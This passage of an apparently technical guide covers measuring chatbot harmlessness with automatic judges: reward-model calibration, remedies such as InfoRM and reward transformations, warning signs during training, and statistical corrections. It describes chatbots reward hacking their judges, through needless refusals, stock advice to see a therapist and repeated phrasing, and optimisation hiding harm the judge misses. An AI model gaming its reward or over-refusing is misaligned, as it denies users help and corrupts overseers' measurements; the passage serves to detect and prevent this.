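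People checked 200 responses from two of the runs that used Jev's probability. Among 60 that Jev had confidently passed and Qwen3Guard had flagged as unsafe or controversial, only eight had a final human label of harmful. The automatic judges therefore overstated the number of confident misses by seven to nine times. People also found these cases hard to judge. The two annotators' kappa was only 0.21, and they never both labelled a confident miss harmful. The percentages in the table are therefore more useful for comparing the start of training with the end than for estimating how much harm got through.

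### Applying the protocol to an HH-RLHF judge

The protocol's structure also works for an HH-RLHF reward model, but its numerical values don't transfer. Calibration needs the most adjustment, because a reward model trained on pairwise comparisons gives neither a probability of harm nor a score with a fixed threshold. An evaluator can instead use the difference in score between two responses to the same prompt, and find the smallest difference at which the reward model agrees with people on 95% of pairs. Single crowdworker labels are too noisy for a 95% target, so each pair needs a majority label from several people.

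The offline checks should count two kinds of confident mistake: scoring a dangerous answer well above a refusal, and scoring a refusal well above a good answer to a safe question. Jev tended to err by passing harmful answers, but Tanwar and Atanasova's results suggest that a harmless-only model will mostly err by rewarding needless refusals, while a mixed model may make both kinds of mistake.

To track harm during training, the evaluator can pair every harmful prompt with a plain refusal and count a response as passed if the judge scores it higher than the refusal. This comparison cancels the shift f(x). A held-out judge then decides which of the passed responses are harmful. The human audit needs no changes. Re-testing after updates matters less for a reward model with public weights, because it stays the same until someone replaces it.

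### Reward models that discard irrelevant information

The simplest remedy tried on this data is to change the mixture of prompts. Bai and colleagues partly fixed their over-cautious chatbots by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning. The reward model's errors remain, but the chatbot gains less reward by exploiting them.

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, changed the reward model itself. They argue that a reward model learns many features that happen to accompany the preferred responses, such as length, and that a chatbot can then exploit those features. Their model, InfoRM, first compresses each response into a short list of numbers, usually 128 or 256, and then calculates the score from that list alone. Training adds a charge for the information in the list:

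loss = −log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) ) + β × ( I(chosen) + I(rejected) )

Here r is the score and I is the KL divergence between a response's list and random noise. Keeping a detail of the response increases I, so the model keeps only details that improve its predictions of people's choices enough to outweigh that increase. The setting β controls how much weight I gets, and 0.1 worked best.

Miao and colleagues noticed that hacked responses landed far from ordinary ones in this compressed space, so they added a penalty to the chatbot's reward. The penalty is proportional to the Mahalanobis distance between the chatbot's response and the starting chatbot's typical responses. This measure accounts for how much the typical responses vary in each direction, so a deviation of a given size adds more to the distance in directions where they vary little.

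The researchers trained reward models on both parts of HH-RLHF and optimised four chatbots with 7 or 8 billion parameters against them. GPT-4 then compared the chatbots' responses, reading each pair in both orders. The table gives wins and losses on prompts from the harmless part; the remaining comparisons were ties. The "KL penalty", the usual safeguard against reward hacking, lowers the reward as the chatbot moves away from its starting point.

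| Chatbot | InfoRM vs. standard model | InfoRM vs. standard model with KL penalty | InfoRM with distance penalty vs. standard model with KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 64% to 8% | 35% to 28% | 43% to 16% |
| Mistral 7B | 69% to 10% | 38% to 33% | 45% to 20% |
| Llama 3 8B | 69% to 7% | 25% to 27% | 42% to 19% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 70% to 6% | 30% to 38% | 34% to 27% |

InfoRM's large wins in the first comparison are against a chatbot with no protection against reward hacking. Against an ordinary KL penalty, InfoRM alone was roughly level on harmless prompts, and it lost more often than it won on two of the four chatbots. It won more often than it lost on all four only when combined with the distance penalty. The evidence for InfoRM is stronger on helpfulness prompts, where the KL penalty limited the chatbots more. On Llama 2, InfoRM alone won 64% of those comparisons and lost 10%.

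Pair accuracy would not have predicted these results. On held-out harmless pairs, the accuracy of InfoRM and the standard model differed by less than half a percentage point for three of the four base models, although InfoRM scored 1 to 4 points higher on RewardBench.

The examples of hacking in the paper closely resemble the problem Anthropic had in 2022. In one, labelled over-cautious, the chatbot apologises that it can't advise on self-harm, then recommends exercise, time management, sleep and a healthy diet, and assures the user that they are loved. Another response condemns violence and illegal behaviour and repeatedly urges the user to look after their mental health. Harmless prompts are affected too. When asked about odd Christmas traditions, a chatbot gives a short list and then repeatedly wishes the user a happy holiday.

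InfoRM reduced this behaviour but did not eliminate it. On helpfulness prompts, GPT-4's ratings no longer fell late in training, but on harmlessness prompts they still declined somewhat until the researchers added the distance penalty. The researchers used GPT-4 both to compare the chatbots and to identify hacked responses, so the same errors could affect both results.

InfoRM also can't correct the labels. It discards information that doesn't help predict the workers' choices. If workers tended to prefer empty replies, emptiness would help predict their choices, so InfoRM would keep that information.

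The same compressed space makes reward hacking detectable. A statistical test flags any response that lies so far from the starting chatbot's responses in this space that such a distance would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The share of flagged responses measures how severe the hacking is. This share stayed low early in training and then rose sharply. Stopping training at that point gave better results than using a KL penalty.

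There are two reasons not to rely on the detector alone. It measures how unusual a response is, so it might miss a flat refusal if the starting chatbot often refused, and it might flag a thoughtful explanation of a kind the starting chatbot almost never wrote. It also works only with InfoRM. In a standard reward model's internal representations, the outliers often weren't hacked responses, so the detector can't simply be added to an existing public judge.

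### Limiting the reward for very high scores

Another approach leaves the reward model alone and changes how training uses its score. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, start from the fact that a raw score rewards every extra point equally, however good the response already is. (They are a different group from the authors of the reward hacking survey.) They choose a reference response that is good enough for the prompt and replace the score r with

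u = log σ( r − r_ref )

where r_ref is the reference response's score. Subtracting it cancels the prompt's unknown shift f(x).

| Score relative to the reference | Transformed reward | Gain from one more point |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | −4.02 | 0.97 |
| −2 | −2.13 | 0.81 |
| 0 | −0.69 | 0.38 |
| 2 | −0.13 | 0.08 |
| 4 | −0.02 | 0.01 |

With the transformation, bad responses gain nearly a full point of reward for each point their raw score improves, but responses well above the reference gain almost nothing. This reduces the pressure toward very high scores, which are the least reliable. Suppose people would prefer one response to the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. If the KL penalty has a weight of 1, training on raw scores multiplies the odds of the second response relative to the first by about ten, while training on transformed scores raises them by only 1%. Smaller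 weights increase both effects.

Wang and colleagues tested this on a small version of Google's PaLM 2 chatbot, using separate helpful and harmless reward models trained on HH-RLHF data from Anthropic's early assistant. For harmlessness, the reference was a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that". Two held-out judges gave the transformed reward higher win rates at every distance from the starting chatbot. One judge was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, so it may share the smaller one's mistakes. The other, a medium-sized PaLM 2 model prompted to compare responses, is more convincing. The study had no human ratings.

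They also looked for a specific shortcut. When they sorted a heavily optimised chatbot's responses by topic, the dominant theme was advice to talk to a professional. They then counted responses that mentioned a therapist, doctor, lawyer or similar. Chatbots trained on the raw harmlessness score exploited this shortcut, and the transformation substantially reduced it. Both parts of the formula mattered in tests on helpfulness. Subtracting the reference without the log-sigmoid made no difference, and applying the log-sigmoid without subtracting the reference made the results worse.

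The transformation also changes how two rewards combine. Suppose one response beats the reference 90% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness, while another beats it 45% of the time on helpfulness and 99% on harmlessness. Their raw scores have the same sum, so very high harmlessness can make up for poor helpfulness. With the transformed rewards and the same penalty weight of 1, training favours the balanced response by a factor of 1.8. This should reduce needless refusals, provided the helpfulness judge gives them low scores.

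The choice of reference is the main unsolved problem. If a stock refusal counts as good enough, the chatbot gains little reward for learning a better reply to a harmful request. The effect can be worse on a safe request, because a judge that scores only harmlessness usually rates a refusal above a good answer. The good answer then falls below the reference, where moving towards a refusal increases the reward most. The transformation limits how far a chatbot can exploit the judge's high scores, but it doesn't correct a judge that ranks responses in the wrong order.

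### Warning signs during training

Whichever remedy developers use, they still need to monitor the chatbot during training. The most useful measure for an HH-RLHF judge is the refusal rate on safe prompts, provided the prompts are hard enough. In one of Lee and colleagues' runs with Qwen2.5, refusals of XSTest's safe questions rose only from 8% to 10%, while refusals on OR-Bench-Hard, a larger set of borderline prompts, rose from 18% to 48%. Refusals on OR-Bench-Hard reached 77% in the second run. Both runs used Jev's probability as the reward, and less harm got through in both, so a developer who tracked only harm would have missed the rise in refusals.

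An easy way to measure repeated phrasing is to count how many responses to a few hundred varied prompts share the same first ten words, and compare the result with the starting chatbot's. It also helps to track stock advice, such as suggestions to see a therapist, on prompts where the advice makes no sense. Searching for known phrases won't find new ones, so someone should sort the responses by topic now and then, or read 50 of them in a row.

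Reward hacking can make a chatbot's replies to sensitive prompts shorter, if it learns to refuse, and its replies to ordinary prompts longer, if it exploits a preference for detail. An overall average can hide both changes, so average length needs to be reported separately for each kind of prompt. Miao and colleagues found that chatbots trained with InfoRM wrote substantially shorter responses than those trained with a standard reward model, which suggests that much of the extra length had come from exploiting the reward model.

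The last sign is a widening gap between the training judge's scores and those of the held-out judges. Once the scores are on a common scale, a developer can look for a training score that keeps rising after the held-out score has levelled off or started to fall. The responses to read first are those on which the judges disagree most.

These figures need to be measured regularly during training, because a single measurement can mislead. In one run that used GPT-4o mini's verdicts as the reward, the chatbot complied with 73% of HarmBench's harmful requests after 100 training steps, 2% after 200 and 8% after 300. A developer who uses a held-out judge's score to decide when to stop training is selecting on that score, so the judge is no longer held out. The final measurement then needs a different judge or human raters.

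## Correcting the estimate and reporting it

An automatic judge can score all of a chatbot's responses, but it makes mistakes. An evaluator can have people label a few hundred of the responses, use those labels to estimate how often the judge is wrong, and then correct the judge's figure for the whole set.

### Correcting a flagged rate

The oldest correction is for a judge that either flags a response as harmful or passes it. A guard classifier already works this way. With a pairwise reward model, an evaluator can flag every response that scores lower than a plain refusal to the same prompt. Sensitivity is the share of harmful responses that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of harmless responses that it passes. The flagged rate mixes correct flags with false alarms:

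flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98, and flags 20% of a chatbot's responses. The true rate of harmful responses is then 0.18/0.78, or 23.1%. Of every 1,000 responses, 231 are harmful, and the judge flags 185 of those plus 15 harmless ones.

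The uncorrected rate is too low here because the judge misses more harmful responses than it wrongly flags harmless ones. For this judge, the two kinds of mistake cancel out at a true rate of 9.1%, and below that the uncorrected rate is too high. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025; not the Lee and colleagues who tested Jev) applies the formula to language-model judges. In its simulations, 95% intervals around the uncorrected rate almost never contained the true rate, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

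The formula works badly when the judge flags very little. If the judge above flagged only 1% of responses, the corrected rate would be −1.3%. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports that three of the four corrected rates for one film catalogue were negative, with a specificity estimate based on three labels. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of customer transaction agents, the judge flagged nothing in a batch where people confirmed 23 defects, and no correction can recover the true rate from a flagged rate of zero.

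### Correcting an average or a win rate

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) doesn't need a threshold. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start from the judge's average on a large unlabelled set and subtract its average error on a small labelled one:

corrected average = judge's average − average of (judge − human) on the labelled set

For a win rate, each verdict counts as 1 if it favours chatbot B and 0 if it favours chatbot A. Suppose B wins on 60% of 2,000 prompts according to the judge. On another 300 prompts, B's win rate is 62% according to the judge and 53% according to people. The judge overstates B's win rate by 9 points on those prompts, so the corrected figure for the 2,000 is 51%, which is close to a tie.

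The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √( Var(judge − human)/m + Var(judge)/N )

with m labelled and N unlabelled responses. If the judge agrees with people on 75% of pairs, which is about the best that Buyl and colleagues' reward models managed on HH-RLHF's harmless test pairs, the margin is 6.0 points. The 300 human labels alone would give 5.6, so using the judge has made the estimate slightly less precise.

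A refinement called PPI++ fixes this by giving the judge a weight, λ:

corrected average = human average + λ × (judge's average on the large set − judge's average on the labelled set)

A λ of 1 gives the original method, and a λ of 0 ignores the judge. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the judge is biased (*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, 2026). In this example the best λ is about 0.44, which gives 52.1% with a margin of 5.0 points. The judge's 2,000 verdicts add about as much precision as 80 more human labels would.

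That is a modest gain, and stronger judges may not do much better on close comparisons. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 matched human preferences between chatbots only 68% of the time.

The weight λ also converts between units, so raw reward model scores can help estimate an average human rating on a scale from 0 to 4. *Regression for the Mean* (2024) uses the same method to estimate how often a chatbot refuses.

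PPI requires that the labelled responses come from the same distribution as the rest, meaning the same chatbot, settings and mix of prompts, and that the judge has not learned from those labels. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that under these conditions PPI is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen formula in large samples.

Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen formula, by contrast, stays unbiased when harm is more common in the labelled set than in the set being evaluated, or less common, as long as sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. An evaluator could therefore label one chatbot's responses and reuse the measured sensitivity and specificity for every later version. This saves a lot of labelling, but the estimate becomes biased if training the chatbot changes either rate.

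### How optimisation breaks the correction

Suppose a developer trains the chatbot against the judge from the first example, and the flagged rate falls from 20% to 5%. With the old error rates, the formula gives a true rate of 3.8%, so harm seems to have fallen sixfold. But if training has cut the judge's sensitivity to 0.40, the true rate is 0.03/0.38, or 7.9%, and harm has fallen only about threefold.

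| Per 1,000 responses (rounded) | Harmful | Harmful and flagged | Harmful but passed | False alarms | Total flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 231 | 185 | 46 | 15 | 200 |
| After, if sensitivity is still 0.80 | 38 | 31 | 8 | 19 | 50 |
| After, if sensitivity is 0.40 | 79 | 32 | 47 | 18 | 50 |

Sensitivity can halve without the chatbot learning any new harmful behaviour. In the last row, training has removed most of the harm the judge could detect and left the harm it missed almost unchanged. The Jev experiments showed a milder version of this pattern. The judge flags 50 responses in both later rows, so scoring more responses with it can't show which row is true.

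Switching to PPI doesn't help if the labels are old. Before training, the judge understated harm by 3.1 percentage points, so PPI would raise the 5% estimate to 8.1%. That is close to the true rate if sensitivity has fallen to 0.40, but more than twice the true rate if sensitivity is unchanged. An evaluator using the old labels could therefore arrive at either 3.8% or 8.1%, depending on which property of the judge's errors they assume has stayed the same.

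Nobody seems to have measured this change for an HH-RLHF judge, but similar judges do change. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of programs and models that check answers during training. One checker rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. They note that nearly all such figures come from fixed sets of responses and may understate what happens during training. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tests this directly by training models with a checker designed to accept some wrong answers close to the right one. By the end of training, the checker accepted almost every wrong answer the models gave.

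Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found in *Know Thy Judge* that the share of harmful responses a safety judge missed rose by up to 24 percentage points when the responses were restyled.

Comparisons between chatbots have the same problem when the judge's error rates differ from one chatbot to another. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a judge has the same overall accuracy on two equally harmful systems but reports harm rates of 46% and 60%.

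A correction based on shared error rates can make such a comparison worse. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had language models judge two other models' answers to biology questions. One model was actually 4.8 points more accurate. With one judge, the uncorrected verdicts put that model 12.7 points behind, and the Rogan–Gladen formula with shared error rates put it 33 points behind. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put it ahead but overstated the lead at 14.9 points. This judge was barely better than chance on one model's answers, and no correction fully makes up for that.

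Landesberg and Narayan (2025) propose a cheaper compromise in *Causal Judge Evaluation*. They calibrate the judge on one system, then label a small sample from each new system and test whether the average error is still zero. In their experiment, which used GPT-5 in place of human labellers, the calibration held for three other systems and failed for one designed to be unhelpful. When it fails, they recalibrate or make no claim about the system's absolute quality. This method is sensible for routine comparisons, but a small sample can easily miss a moderate change in the average error. A chatbot optimised against the judge needs a full new set of human labels, as does every later version trained further against it.

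### Which responses people should label

A simple random sample of the chatbot's responses is the safest choice because it satisfies PPI's main assumption and is easy to analyse. But it contains few harmful responses when harm is rare. Among 400 random responses from the trained chatbot, about 32 would be harmful, so an estimated sensitivity of 0.40 would have a margin of error of 17 percentage points.

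The alternative is to stratify, which means dividing the responses into groups by score and sampling a set number from each. Suppose the judge flags 100 of 2,000 responses. People label all 100, plus 300 of the 1,900 it passed, and find 63 harmful responses in the first group and 15 in the second. Each labelled response in the second group represents about 6.3 passed responses, so the judge missed an estimated 95 harmful responses. The estimated sensitivity is therefore 63/158, or 40%, and the estimated rate of harm is 158/2,000, or 7.9%. Calculating sensitivity as 63/78, or 81%, would be wrong because it leaves out the passed responses that nobody labelled.

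An evaluator who labelled only the flagged responses would learn how many were false alarms but nothing about the missed harm, which is 60% of the total in this example. To estimate the overall rate as precisely as possible, about nine in ten labels should go to passed responses.

Some of the responses that people check should come from those the judge scores as safest, because a chatbot that has learned to exploit the judge may produce harmful responses that get these scores. If people find no harm in 50 such responses, the rate of harmful responses in that group could still be as high as 6%.

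The sampling plan should be fixed in advance. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most work on PPI for AI evaluation assumes a fixed plan, and it develops a separate method for choosing comparisons based on earlier results. The labelling form should also hide the judge's verdict, which might influence the raters.

### How wide the interval should be

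The estimates of sensitivity and specificity are uncertain too, and this widens the interval. For the Rogan–Gladen formula, Lee and colleagues give a margin of error that, without small-sample adjustments, is

1.96 × √( F(1 − F)/N + T²·Se(1 − Se)/m₁ + (1 − T)²·Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ ) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Here F is the flagged rate among N responses, T is the corrected rate, Se is sensitivity and Sp is specificity. People labelled m₁ responses as harmful and m₀ as harmless. Scoring more responses with the reward model shrinks only the first term. The division at the end increases the uncertainty when the judge is weak, because Se + Sp − 1 falls from 0.78 to 0.38 when sensitivity halves.

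The table applies these formulas to the chatbot before and after training. For each version, it assumes that the judge scored 2,000 responses, that people labelled another 400 random responses, and that the samples match the true rates.

| Method | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged rate, uncorrected | 20.0% ± 1.8 | 5.0% ± 1.0 |
| Human labels alone | 23.1% ± 4.1 | 7.9% ± 2.6 |
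| Rogan–Gladen | 23.1% ± 3.6 | 7.9% ± 5.5 |
| PPI | 23.1% ± 3.0 | 7.9% ± 2.7 |
| PPI++ | 23.1% ± 2.7 | 7.9% ± 2.4 |

The uncorrected rate has the narrowest interval in both columns, but neither interval contains the true rate. After training, the Rogan–Gladen interval is twice as wide as the one from human labels alone. Even with PPI++, 400 human labels give only as much precision as about 490 would alone, compared with about 915 before training. Optimising against a judge can therefore remove most of its value for measurement, and the evaluator may do just as well by reporting the human labels alone.

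Lee and colleagues found something similar with ordinary chatbots. They tested seven language-model judges on human votes between chatbots, and none was accurate enough for the Rogan–Gladen correction to give a better estimate than the same number of human labels. One of them was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for developers who only need to show that harm is below some limit. The pass mark is the flagged rate expected from a chatbot exactly at that limit, lowered to allow for uncertainty. For a limit of 7% harmful, the error rates from before training give an expected flagged rate of 7.5%, and the allowance lowers the pass mark to 5.8%. The trained chatbot passes because only 5% of its responses are flagged, even though 7.9% are harmful. With fresh error rates, the expected flagged rate is 4.7%, so the chatbot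 fails even before the allowance for uncertainty.

Feng and colleagues also advise choosing the judge on separate data, which avoids another winner's curse.

### What to report

A reader can assess a harmlessness result only if the report includes the following.

1. **The judge.** Give its exact name and version, the parts of HH-RLHF or other data that trained it, the input layout and any threshold.
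2. **Its role in development.** List any use of the judge to train the chatbot, filter data, or select responses or checkpoints. Mention it if the chatbot and judge learned from the same labels.
3. **What counts as a failure.** Define harm, and state how many responses the chatbot gave to each prompt. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss an attack that succeeds if any of 392 responses is harmful. A prompt that draws a harmful response 1% of the time would then fail 98% of the time.
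4. **Harmful and safe prompts separately.** Include the rate of refusals on safe prompts.
5. **Human agreement on this chatbot's own responses.** Give the number of labels, the sampling method, how well the raters agreed with each other, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity with intervals. Fiedler recommends giving these figures for every model in a comparison.
6. **Uncorrected and corrected figures.** Name the correction, and say whether the interval covers uncertainty in the judge's error rates.

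The claim should then go no further than the evidence.

| Evidence | Strongest claim it supports |
|---|---|
| Higher score from a judge used in training or selection | The chatbot has become better at scoring well with this judge |
| Higher score from a held-out judge | A judge that played no part in training also prefers the new responses |
| Lower corrected rate of harm, with fresh human labels for both versions | The new version gives fewer harmful responses to prompts like these |
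| The same, with no rise in refusals of safe prompts | The reduction in harm did not come at the cost of more needless refusals on the safe prompts tested |

In the worked example, the developer could report that the share of harmful responses to red-teaming prompts fell from 23.1% to 7.9%, a drop of 15.2 percentage points with a margin of error of 3.6 points.
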